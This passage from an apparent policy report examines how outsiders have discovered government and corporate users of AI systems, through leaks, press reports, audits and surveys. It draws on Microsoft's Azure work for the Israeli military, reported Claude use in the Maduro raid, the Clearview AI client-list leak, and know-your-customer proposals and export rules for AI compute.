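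Both investigations show a very steep rise, but their figures of 64 and 200 are far apart. They used slightly different starting points and may have counted different services, and an outsider without the files cannot tell which figure is more accurate. Because both figures are ratios, even a modest total would look dramatic if pre-war use was small.

Neither set of records showed what the military had asked the models to do, but interviews provided some details. An Israeli intelligence officer told AP that the military used Azure to transcribe and translate intercepted calls and messages and to search them for patterns. Analysts could then check the results against the army's own targeting systems. About a third of the purchases in the leaked records were meant for "air-gapped" systems, which have no connection to the internet. +972 took this as a sign that the purchases might have been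 used for combat and intelligence rather than office work.

According to *Microsoft says it provided AI to Israeli military for war* (Biesecker, Burke and Mednick, 2025), Microsoft first publicly acknowledged the sales on 15 May 2025, nearly three months after AP's report. The company had interviewed dozens of employees, reviewed documents and hired an outside firm, which it did not name. It had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza.

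In the same statement, Microsoft (2025) conceded that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers or devices, and that it could not see the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied. "By definition, our reviews do not cover these situations," it wrote. If a third of the AI purchases really went to isolated systems, the review probably missed a good part of the most sensitive use. Finding no evidence of harm in the rest is therefore weak evidence about overall use.

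### What Microsoft found when it looked again

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, again with +972 and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, had been storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure since 2022. The plan dated back to a late 2021 meeting between the unit's commander and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, according to AURDIP's *'A million calls an hour'*, a copy of the Guardian's story. Microsoft says nobody told Nadella what kind of data the unit meant to store. Leaked documents referred to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in the Netherlands, though it was unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200.

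Microsoft, whose terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians, opened a second review on 15 August, run by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September it cut off a Defence Ministry unit's access to some cloud storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees that the company had found evidence for "elements" of the Guardian's story, including the Dutch storage and the use of AI services. He also thanked the newspaper, whose sources outside the company had information that Microsoft's privacy commitments kept it from seeing.

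Microsoft had the customer's name, contract and bills, but it learned about the customer's conduct from a newspaper. In May, the obstacle had been that Microsoft had no technical means of seeing into isolated servers. This time Unit 8200's files were on Microsoft's own machines, but the company had promised customers not to read their content. Its investigators looked only at business records such as accounts, emails and internal messages. They could confirm that the ministry used the services but could not examine the recordings, so the central allegation of mass surveillance still rests mainly on the Guardian's sources and documents.

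Some of Microsoft's employees may have known more than its head office. An intelligence officer told +972 that Azure's developers had become so embedded they seemed to be "already working with the unit". In May 2026 the head of Microsoft Israel left after an internal investigation. According to The Decoder, the Israeli newspaper Globes reported that the investigators had asked whether the subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems.

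The second review ended in June 2026 (Arab News, *Microsoft to tighten human rights controls*, 2026), with its findings unchanged. In its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft promises stricter checks before national security contracts and closer scrutiny of how it manages employees' security clearances outside the United States. Employees can also now report concerns anonymously inside the company. This could bring misuse to management's attention sooner, but fewer employees might go to reporters, and the public would then learn less.

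The cut-off seems to have had little effect on Unit 8200. Berger (2025) recounts in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* that Israeli military officials told local media the unit had backed up its data beforehand and that operations were unharmed. The officials had an obvious interest in saying so, but the Guardian's sources also said that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, which would let the same use continue with a different supplier.

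### Claude and the Maduro raid

American special operations forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's president, in a raid on 3 January 2026. On 13 February, the Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that the military had used Claude in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Méndez and Babu of Reuters relayed the report that day but could not immediately verify it. The Pentagon, the White House, Anthropic and Palantir did not immediately answer their questions.

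The partnership was already public. Anthropic had made Claude available in late 2024 on a Palantir platform approved for material up to "secret", according to Scientific American's *How Anthropic's safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon*. Only the particular use was hidden, and it is still unclear. Axios' *Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud* (2026) cites two sources who said the military used Claude during the raid. One person told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the military had used Claude and Palantir's technology to prepare for it.

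The task matters because Anthropic's rules prohibited using Claude to support violence, design weapons or carry out surveillance. Summarising documents beforehand might have been acceptable, but picking out targets might not have been. Outsiders who didn't know the task couldn't tell whether the military had broken the rules.

Accounts also differ on what Anthropic knew. Daily Sabah's *US reportedly used Anthropic's AI model Claude in Maduro capture* (2026) carries the Journal's version, and Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) includes a different one from a senior official. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Cost of Conscience* (2026) relays Anthropic's reply. According to a source in Fox News' *AI tool Claude helped capture Venezuelan dictator Maduro* (2026), the company could see much more about its users than it later described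 in court.

| Who gave the account | What they said | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| The Wall Street Journal | After the raid, an Anthropic employee asked a counterpart at Palantir how the operation had used Claude | Daily Sabah |
| A senior administration official | An Anthropic executive asked a Palantir executive whether the raid had used Claude, in a way that implied disapproval | Axios |
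| Anthropic | The conversation was about "Usage Policy questions", namely its limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance | NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive | Anthropic did not raise concerns with Palantir about the raid | Axios |
| An unnamed source "familiar with the matter" | Anthropic can see both classified and unclassified use, and is confident that all of it followed the rules | Fox News |
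| Anthropic, in its April court filing | It has no view of its models once the Pentagon has deployed them | Axios |

The first two accounts differ over whether the question was if the military used Claude or how it did. Someone who asks how already knows about the use but not its purpose, while someone who asks if doesn't know that Claude was used at all. A company that could already see everything its model did on classified networks would have little reason to ask either question.

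The source quoted by Fox News may have meant something weaker, such as summaries that Palantir passed on. This would fit Anthropic's statement to Fox News that it works closely with its partners to ensure compliance. Most likely, Anthropic knew little more than what its partner chose to tell it, but this is a guess. Every account in the table comes from a party to the dispute or from someone whose interests readers cannot judge, and Anthropic declined to comment on whether any particular operation had used Claude.

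The Pentagon treated the reported question as a provocation. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei until that Friday to allow the military unrestricted use of Claude. If he refused, the Pentagon would either cut ties with Anthropic and label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it adapt the model, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Hegseth also told Amodei that no company could object to individual uses. The Pentagon later applied the label, and Anthropic went to court. Other suppliers have presumably noticed, and some may now hesitate to ask a military customer how it used their model.

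### What depends on the source

Reporting depends less on the consent of the AI system's user than records requests do. Neither the Israeli military nor the Pentagon agreed to any of these disclosures, and neither could stop them by claiming an exemption. Reporting needs one person with access who is willing to take a risk, or a user careless enough to publish the information.

Such people are more common in some countries and companies than in others. Google had thousands of employees who objected to military work and could say so without going to prison. For its reporting on the Chinese army, Reuters had only what researchers had chosen to publish. This channel is therefore likely to reveal more about American suppliers and their customers than about countries where leaking is more dangerous or companies whose staff approve of the work.

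The delay before disclosure ranged from six weeks for the Maduro raid to six years for the police software in New Orleans, and it seems to have had little to do with how secret the programme was. The raid was famous and two organisations were already quarrelling over it, while the police software was a routine arrangement that nobody who knew about it objected to.

Confirmation is rarer than the number of articles suggests. Google confirmed its role within a day, and Microsoft confirmed part of the story about Unit 8200 after seven weeks. The Journal, Axios and the Inquirer all cited unnamed people in their reports on Claude, and readers cannot tell whether these were different people. If all three relied on the same source, together they are no stronger than one report. An overseer with legal powers could question the sources or inspect the system, but a reader can only judge the outlet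 by its record.

Publicity changed the behavior of suppliers more reliably than that of users. New Orleans, a city with an elected mayor and council, gave up its software, but the Pentagon and Unit 8200 seem to have carried on with other suppliers. The change in suppliers' behavior is still an achievement for anyone who wants companies to follow their own rules, since Microsoft's first review had found nothing wrong. But an army's use of AI may become harder to track when it moves from a supplier under scrutiny to one that reporters have not yet examined.

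The absence of a news report is very weak evidence that an agency does not use AI. Suppose an overseer thinks an intelligence agency is 80% likely to use a frontier model, and guesses that reporters uncover one such user in ten. If no report about the agency ever appears, the formula from the first section lowers the estimate only to about 78%.

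## 2020: a stolen client list shows who used Clearview AI

Reporters usually learn about users of an AI system one at a time, but in February 2020 they obtained records of nearly every organisation that had tried Clearview AI's face recognition product. The records let outsiders check what the company and its users had said in public.

### What Clearview had claimed

The New York Times published an exposé of Clearview in January 2020. According to BuzzFeed News, chief executive Hoan Ton-That told the paper that the company was working with 600 law enforcement agencies and had provided its software to the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. In February he said that the tool was only for law enforcement and that the company was "focused on doing business in USA and Canada".

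At first there was reason to think 600 was too high. BuzzFeed News found at least two cases in which Clearview had suggested it was working with a police department when it had only sent a lead to a tip line. Ton-That would not say exactly how many police forces paid for the software.

### The breach and the logs

On 26 February the Daily Beast, an American news site, reported that Clearview had told its customers in a notice that an intruder had gained access to its customer list, the number of accounts each customer had set up and the number of searches each had run. According to ID Tech Wire, the notice said that the intruder had not obtained any law enforcement agency's search history. The stolen data would therefore show how many searches a police force had run, but not whose faces it had looked for. Biometric Update's *Controversial biometrics firm reports facial recognition client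 list breached* pointed out that Clearview did not call the incident a hack and said that its systems were not compromised. Clearview's lawyer, Tor Ekeland, said the company had patched the flaw.

The next day BuzzFeed News published an analysis of Clearview's internal logs. Engadget's *Clearview AI leak names businesses using its facial recognition database* (2020) treated these logs and the stolen list as the same. The ACLU (2020) said the list had reportedly leaked through a security flaw. Input, a technology site, wrote instead that a Clearview employee had sent the documents. BuzzFeed News described its source only as someone who feared retribution from the company or the agencies named.

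The logs also gave the date of each organisation's last search, which Clearview's notice did not list. The two sets of data evidently overlap, but the published accounts do not establish that they are the same. If Input is right, the logs reached the public through an insider and the breach was a separate event.

### How many users there were

Press reports gave the number of clients as either 2,900 or 2,200. The logs listed about 2,900 institutions, but some had never logged in or never run a search. BuzzFeed News counted only those with at least one account and one search, which left 2,228 organisations in 27 countries. Together they had run nearly 500,000 searches. Fortune (2020) mistakenly described the 2,200 as law enforcement agencies, but the total also includes shops, banks and universities.

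BuzzFeed News later counted 1,803 American public bodies in the data, three times as many as Ton-That had claimed. Most of the organisations in the logs were on free trials, so Ton-That may have meant only agencies with closer ties to the company.

The claim about law enforcement was false. The department store chain Macy's had a paid contract and had run more than 6,000 searches, and Kohl's, another chain, had run more than 2,000. The National Basketball Association (NBA), the casino company Las Vegas Sands, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and 46 financial institutions had also tried the tool. More than 50 educational institutions appeared in the logs, including two high schools.

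The logs also included organisations in at least 25 countries besides the United States and Canada. A research centre in Saudi Arabia received access in February 2020, the same month Ton-That said the company was focused on the United States and Canada.

Some users had also been misleading about their use of Clearview. New York's police department had denied any formal relationship with the company, yet more than 30 of its officers had accounts and had run over 11,000 searches, the most of any organisation. Bank of America insisted it had never been a client and would not explain the more than 1,900 searches under its name. The NBA said it had run a limited test and had never been a client.

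An organisation's statement that it is not a client can be literally true if "client" means someone who pays. An overseer would do better to ask whether anyone in the organisation has ever used the product. Even then, the answer may be wrong. Home Depot said it did not use Clearview, but the logs showed five accounts and nearly 100 searches.

### Asking 1,803 public bodies

In 2021 BuzzFeed News went back to the data, which ran from 2018 to February 2020, and asked all 1,803 American public bodies in it, from small-town police to the Air Force, whether their staff had used Clearview. ID Tech Wire (2021) gave four figures for how the bodies responded, which add up to 1,803.

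| Response | Bodies | Share of all 1,803 | Share of the 642 that replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed use | 335 | 19% | 52% |
| Denied use | 210 | 12% | 33% |
| Replied without saying either way | 97 | 5% | 15% |
| Did not reply | 1,161 | 64% | – |

BuzzFeed News now lists 337 confirmations and 1,159 bodies that did not reply, presumably because two answered late. The percentages stay the same. Only 36% of the bodies replied at all, and 39% of the 545 that gave a clear answer denied any use.

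Another 69 bodies at first denied that their staff had used the tool, then investigated and found that they had. If all 69 are among the 335 confirmations, the first clear answers were 279 denials and 266 confirmations. A reporter who accepted those first answers would have recorded at least 69 wrong denials, about a quarter of all the denials.

Most of the 69 were probably sincere. Clearview gave free trials to almost anyone with a government or police email address, usually for 30 days with unlimited searches. An email to police in Lakeland, Florida, promised "No strings attached" and said installation took one minute. Because officers could sign up without approval and their departments received no bill, a police chief who checked the contracts would have found no record of Clearview.

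Eric Thunberg, a police captain in Chula Vista, California, told BuzzFeed News, "Our officers can't sign up for something like that on their own." He then searched more thoroughly and found that a few had signed up in 2019 to investigate threats against schools. Tacoma, Washington, also denied use at first, but one officer there had run nearly 800 searches during a year-long trial. An instructor at a Washington National Guard training centre had signed up without permission and added the software to a course for police officers.

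Formal bans did not always stop police from using Clearview. Police in Alameda, California, kept using it for at least two months after the city council voted against face recognition in December 2019. Officers in Raleigh, North Carolina, signed up for free trials after their department ended its contract and told them to stop. In Los Angeles, where police had told Garvie and colleagues in 2016 that they had no relevant records, more than 25 officers ran nearly 475 searches without authorisation.

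Ignorance does not explain every denial. The sheriff's office in Bergen County, New Jersey, denied using Clearview, but the data attributed more than 7,800 searches to it. Management seems unlikely to have overlooked so many, unless the entry was wrong.

BuzzFeed News found entries with misspelled names and agencies placed in the wrong state, and it removed any organization whose existence it could not confirm (*Your Local Police Department Might Have Used This Facial Recognition Tool*). Some searches were trivial, such as a demonstration at a trade show or an officer looking up a colleague, and an agency might honestly not regard these as use.

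The survey is a rare measure of how well asking agencies directly works. If all 1,803 bodies were users, asking identified 19% of them. If an overseer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that an agency is a user, and the agency does not confirm it, the chance is still about 45% by the formula in the first section. Asking would probably work even less well without a leaked list, because BuzzFeed News could point each agency to a record of its own searches, which gave officials a reason to look again.

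Clearview tightened its free trials after March 2020. It required a superior's approval and an administrator to monitor use, according to emails that BuzzFeed News obtained through a records request. Utah's legislature passed a bill banning state agencies from accepting such trials.

### What auditors and regulators found

Congress's auditors had the same difficulty as the news site, despite having more authority. GAO's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) draws on a survey of 42 federal agencies that employ law enforcement officers. It found that 13 of 14 agencies could not say which outside systems, owned by states, cities or companies, their staff used.

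Officials at one agency told the GAO that its employees did not use any outside system, then polled the staff and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches on one. At another agency, staff had to answer from memory. The Internal Revenue Service's criminal investigators did not track outside systems because they did not own them, and the Postal Inspection Service considered tracking to be the owner's job.

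Ten agencies told the GAO they had used Clearview between April 2018 and March 2020. Five others, including the Capitol Police and the Transportation Security Administration, reported using some form of face recognition but not Clearview. The leaked data listed searches by staff at all five, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Government Watchdog May Have Missed Clearview AI Use*. That spring, two of the five had admitted to BuzzFeed News that some employees might have tried it. A GAO spokesperson replied that the agencies reported their own use and had several chances to correct their answers.

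If the leaked data are accurate about all five, the GAO's survey found at most 10 of 15 users. That is a much higher share than BuzzFeed News found, probably because federal agencies seldom ignore a congressional auditor. But the GAO could learn only what managers knew and were willing to report.

The GAO recommended that all 13 agencies start tracking. Several have, including the FBI, which made one branch responsible for tracking face recognition systems. According to the GAO, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives still had no complete tracking mechanism as of March 2026, because the Justice Department had put its final policy on hold.

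On 29 January 2020, Canada's federal privacy commissioner's office asked the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, whether it was using Clearview. The RCMP denied it. The force admitted using Clearview after the press reported the theft of a client list that included the RCMP, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (2021).

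Free trials explain the RCMP's denial less well. Seventeen of its 19 accounts were unpaid, but it had bought the other two licences in October 2019 for its centre on child exploitation. An internal check of contracts should have found that purchase. The commissioner's office called the denial inaccurate but did not accuse the force of lying.

The RCMP's account of how much it had used the software was also incomplete. In May 2020 it reported 78 uses: 19 to identify victims, 14 to find suspects on the run and 45 for tests. Clearview's records showed 521 searches. The RCMP said one "use" could include several searches for the same person. The commissioner's office accepted that this was possible, but said it did not account for the searches, and concluded that the RCMP had not explained about 85% of them.

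The office also found that the RCMP had broken the Privacy Act, because Clearview had collected the photographs unlawfully. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint investigation of Clearview AI, Inc* (2021), federal and provincial regulators had concluded that the company's collection was unlawful. The RCMP rejected the finding against it but agreed to improve its controls.

Police elsewhere in Canada had used Clearview too. British Columbia's privacy regulator, OIPC BC, reported 48 accounts nationwide, but BuzzFeed News' data showed about 150 for Toronto's police alone. The regulator was probably counting organisations, since BuzzFeed's data listed at least 41 Canadian public bodies.

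Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, investigated after media reports that the police were using Clearview. It found that a few employees had done so without authorisation, and fined the police authority 2.5 million kronor (about €250,000), partly for lacking organisational measures to keep such use lawful. The use lasted from autumn 2019 until 3 March 2020, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish police fined for unlawful use of facial-recognition app*, so it continued for several days after the breach became public.

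Finland's National Bureau of Investigation first denied using Clearview AI, then confirmed a few weeks later that its officers had run nearly 120 searches. Its leadership learned of the searches only from a reporter's question, according to BuzzFeed News' *Clearview AI Offered Free Trials To Police Around The World* (2021). The bureau reported a possible data breach to Finland's data protection ombudsman. In both countries, the police linked their officers' use of the tool to a 2019 event at Europol, the European Union's police agency, where outside participants presented it to officers from many countries.

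### How useful a breach is to an overseer

The Clearview data probably covered more of the company's users than any request, survey or news investigation could. Clearview ran every search on its own system and logged it under an account, so its records should have included every organisation that used the software directly.

The data did not cover organisations that had somebody else run the search. The Illinois secretary of state's office had run nearly 8,900 searches and said it used the software to assist other law enforcement agencies. Those agencies would not appear in the logs unless they had their own accounts. The US Park Police told the GAO of a similar arrangement, in which a state agency used a private company's free trial to help identify a body found in a park.

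The list also went out of date quickly. Ton-That said that 3,100 law enforcement agencies had used Clearview by March 2021. If that is right and all of them were American, the data from a year earlier was missing at least 1,300 of them. Overseers cannot count on another theft to provide an updated list, and Clearview had already fixed the flaw.

Stolen data are hard to authenticate. BuzzFeed News said it had authenticated the logs in 2020. Ekeland claimed they contained "numerous inaccuracies", but would not comment further. In 2021 Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed the data. Outsiders could not recheck the analysis because BuzzFeed News had published its interpretation but not the dataset, as Techdirt noted in *Documents Show Hundreds Of Cops Have Run Clearview Searches*.

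The best evidence that the logs were genuine came from the agencies themselves and from Canada's privacy commissioner. More than 300 agencies confirmed that their staff had used the tool, many after an internal check. The leaked data showed more than 450 searches by the RCMP by February 2020, which is consistent with the 521 in records the commissioner's office later saw, since the force kept its access until July. This evidence supports the data as a whole but does not prove any individual entry, and an organization that denies using the tool has no easy way to prove it.

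An overseer would also have wanted to know the purpose of the searches, which would have been much more dangerous to release. Interpol and the RCMP used Clearview to identify children in images of sexual abuse. Stolen search histories could have exposed those children and people the police had wrongly suspected. The breach did relatively little harm to third parties because it revealed so little about why people were searched for. The lawsuits against Clearview offered a lawful way to obtain some of the company's records, with a judge deciding who could see them.

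It is unclear whether any frontier AI company has lost a comparable customer list since then, and such a theft could happen without becoming public. The public learned of Clearview's notice to customers because the Daily Beast obtained a copy. Another company's customers might keep such a notice to themselves, and a thief might sell the list instead of giving it to a reporter. The outsiders who gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 2026 reached a model rather than a customer list.

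A list stolen from a frontier company would probably also include a smaller share of users than Clearview's did. Clearview signed up its users directly, whereas a frontier developer's list would miss many of the users who get access through hosts and resellers. To identify them, a thief would need the hosts' and resellers' records as well.

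## From 2021: proposals to make suppliers identify their customers

A stolen customer list can identify customers only from the details the supplier collected at sign-up, and Clearview asked for little more than a police email address. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules would require suppliers to collect much more.

### How a bank does it

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, modelled their scheme on American banking. When a small trading company wants to open an account, the bank asks for its name, address and tax number and checks them against incorporation papers or an official register. The bank then has to identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. The US definition that Egan and Heim use covers anyone who has substantial control over the company or owns at least 25% of it.

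The bank screens the names against sanctions lists and rates how risky the customer is. It asks more questions of a company owned by another company in a secretive jurisdiction than of a local bakery. Once the account is open, the bank watches for payments that do not fit what the customer said about its business. It reports suspicious ones to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, without telling the customer. It keeps the identity records for five years after the account closes.

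Most of this depends on correctly identifying a company's owners. If a bank does not know that a sanctioned person owns a company, checking the company's name against a sanctions list will not reveal the connection.

### From hackers' servers to AI training

The idea reached computing because of hackers rather than AI. Foreign attackers could rent American servers under false names, launch an attack from them and move on before investigators arrived. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records. The companies would have duties only once the department issued the rules. Egan and Heim pointed out that in 2023 American cloud companies still had no obligation to check who was renting their most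 advanced AI chips.

Egan and Heim were more worried about Chinese AI developers than about hackers. Since October 2022, US export controls had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet. They nevertheless opposed a complete ban on renting, because a cloud company can cut off a tenant at any time, which is impossible with an exported chip, and because a ban would push China towards its own technology.

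Their scheme would apply only to very large customers. They proposed a threshold in total computing operations, set at first to about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then leading models. Only a handful of models would have crossed it. Cloud companies can estimate the total from their bills, which record the type of chip and the hours of use. For example, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would perform roughly 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, a little above outside estimates for GPT-4.

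Since a customer may buy more time later, the cloud company would set warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim expected few customers to reach it unexpectedly, because anybody who wants thousands of connected chips usually has to negotiate with a sales team first.

The customer would provide proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and board members, and a general statement of what it wanted the computing power for. The file would also include the date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government ID number of each beneficial owner and key employee. The cloud company would check these details against official registers.

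The supplier would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile. One sign might be that the customer is on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply with certain goods without a licence. Others might be strong ties to a country of concern, money of unclear origin, or a request for far more computing power than the leading models need.

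Under this scheme the cloud company would not read its customers' data or code, so it could not easily confirm what they were doing. Training a model and running a finished one can both take a lot of computing power, so the amount a customer uses does not reliably show which they are doing. Some cloud companies also sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see the data or code being processed. Patterns in power use and network traffic are a partial substitute for inspection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites software that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody had systematically tested it on customers who were trying to disguise their work.

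Customers could also split a project among, say, five cloud companies, keeping each order just below the threshold so that no company would see the project's full size. Egan and Heim suggest that the companies compare customer lists, if antitrust law allows it, using a cryptographic method called private set intersection. The method shows two companies which customers they share without revealing the rest of either list.

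Requiring suppliers to identify their customers would not help if a customer used five shell companies with different names. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal register of beneficial owners, due to start in January 2024, would make it harder to hide this way. In March 2025, however, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting to the register. When a customer is a Delaware shell company, a cloud company will often have to rely on what the customer says about who owns it.

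### The 2024 proposal

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, extended the idea to AI. It directed Commerce to propose rules that would require cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models, and that would also cover foreign resellers of American cloud services. In January 2024 Commerce published a proposed rule to carry out both these instructions and the 2021 order.

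The proposal would have required every American company that rents out basic computing infrastructure to have a written programme for identifying customers. The company would have had to question every customer to find out who was foreign. For foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners, it would have collected names, addresses, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses they used to access the account, and kept these records for two years after the account closed. Unlike Egan and Heim's scheme, the identification requirement had no size threshold, although a company with a strong programme against abuse could have applied for an exemption.

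Foreign resellers would have needed their own identification programmes, and American companies would have had to drop resellers that failed to comply. This would have addressed one gap in the supply chain, at least for resellers with a contract. Companies would still have had to rely on their ordinary checks to catch unofficial resellers posing as customers.

The AI part would have applied when a cloud company knew that a foreign customer was training a large model that could assist in malicious cyber activity. The company would have had 15 days to tell Commerce who the customer was, roughly how many operations the training would take, when it would start and finish, and how the customer protected the model.

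Trump revoked Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the reports on AI training. His own 2021 order apparently still stands, but Commerce does not seem to have issued a final rule under it, so the proposal is not binding. Ansari's hardware paper treats Order 14110 as a working precedent for identity checks on cloud customers. That seems too strong, since those checks never got beyond a draft.

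### What binds anyone in December 2026

Customer checks became compulsory another way, through controls on chip exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in the Federal Register, changed how Commerce reviews licence applications for certain chips. One condition for exports to China is that the final recipient must use "rigorous" KYC procedures to stop unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. The company doing the checks may therefore be a Chinese data centre, whose files American officials would probably find hard to inspect.

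The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts exports of advanced chips to overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. To comply, data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checking for indirect ownership or control from those places.

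According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the exporter needs a licence if it has "knowledge" that a data centre will exceed the limit for such customers. Under export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a company cannot protect itself by not asking. Data centres that were already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

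The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. About 760 H100s would reach it. At the working speed in the earlier example, they would take about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the rule affects customers far smaller than the ones Egan and Heim had in mind.

However, the rule depends much more on where a customer's parent company is than on what the customer does. The main exception is that commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use, do not need the new licence. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia also seems to fall outside the rule, because nobody has exported those chips.

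Ownership is a weak point here too. The Entity List restricts the organisations it names, and a 2025 rule would have extended the restrictions to certain affiliates. The government has suspended that rule until 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

Congress has considered going further with the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would let Commerce directly control foreigners' remote use of American chips, including chips inside the United States. The House passed it in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee, where it remained in August. The bill would not itself require anyone to identify customers.

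U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would require large developers of AI models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor to check that they follow it. The framework must cover topics such as cybersecurity and the response to serious incidents, but need not cover the identity of customers. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so the bill would probably reveal little about military users. It had not left committee in the House by September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, unless they become law first.

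In Europe, the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. It gives limiting access to vetted users as an example of a safety measure. Signing the code is voluntary, and signatories can choose other measures.

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who must check customers because of it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13984 (2021) | Apparently in force, but addressed to Commerce | Nobody |
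| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Revoked in January 2025 | Nobody |
| Proposed cloud rule (2024) | Apparently never made final | Nobody |
| Licence policy for chips to China (January 2026) | In force | Recipients of chips under these licences |
| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | In force | Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories that the rule covers |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed by the House only | Nobody |
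| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in the House | Nobody |
| EU code of practice (2025) | Voluntary | Nobody |

### Renting computers and querying models

The two binding measures concern people who use chips, but most undisclosed users of frontier AI never rent one. They send questions to a finished model and pay for the answers, as Peter Kyle and the city staff in Everett did. The 2024 proposal would also have missed them, because it covered services that let customers run software of their choice. Egan and Heim explicitly excluded the use of finished models from their scheme.

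Checking the users of a finished model means checking far more customers than checking those who train one. A developer training a large model is a single identifiable customer with a long contract and a bill in the millions. A company that sells a model's answers may have millions of customers, many of whom spend only a few dollars, and many of the requests come from software. In *Beyond Training*, a September 2026 study of controls on finished models, Ansari concludes that the legal basis for checks could be much the same, but that nobody has worked out how to run them at this scale.

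Thresholds based on training computation also miss some powerful systems. A developer can get better results from a smaller model by having it attempt a problem many times or reason for longer. In Ansari's example, an ability that would normally take 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴ if the model does more computation when it answers. That model would fall below the EU's threshold for its strictest duties, which is 10²⁵.

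Ansari rated twenty possible controls on the use of finished models, relying on technical documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. For fifteen of the controls, at least one major company already had the underlying technology in production. Authenticated accounts with traceable requests are among the fifteen, so a government that required them could expect companies to comply fairly soon. A second rater assessed seven of the twenty, gave five the same score and differed by one point on the other two. This small check gives some reason to think the ratings are not just one person's opinion.

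A control can be ready for use and still fail against a capable opponent. Ansari considered thirteen of the twenty controls adequate against a user with few resources, six against one with moderate resources, and three against one as capable as an intelligence service.

The results are worse when a state runs the model itself. Seventeen controls were rated inadequate and three partly effective: running the model in sealed hardware that can prove which model it is, signing an agent's actions cryptographically, and limiting how many requests an account can send. The rating for request limits seems doubtful, because a state with enough chips and a downloaded model would not need a commercial platform, though Ansari argues that even a state would need one to operate at commercial scale. The general finding does not depend much on individual ratings, because nearly all the controls are applied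 on a supplier's platform, which a state running its own model can avoid.

Even a supplier's complete file on a customer may identify the wrong person for some purposes. A company's KYC file describes its owners and directors, not every employee with a login. In June 2026, the government's export directive required Anthropic to know which of its users were foreign nationals, and a KYC file would not have shown this.

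### The case against, and the replies

Cloud companies object to the cost. They sign up small customers automatically, and checking a customer's identity can cost more than that customer spends in a month. Experience in banking suggests the total could be high. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. They reply that their scheme would affect only a few very large customers, whom the biggest cloud companies already investigate to make sure they will be paid. This is a good answer for their own scheme, but not for the 2024 proposal, which would have covered foreign accounts of every size.

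Civil-liberties advocates worry mainly about the loss of anonymity. A dissident abroad who rents a small server to publish a website may have good reason not to give an American company their name and a record of their internet addresses. A government could demand these records, or a thief could steal them. The Clearview breach would have been far more harmful if the list had included home addresses and passport numbers. Egan and Heim again reply that the threshold would exclude private individuals, since none of them spends tens of millions of dollars on training. They would also have the supplier look at chip-hours, not content.

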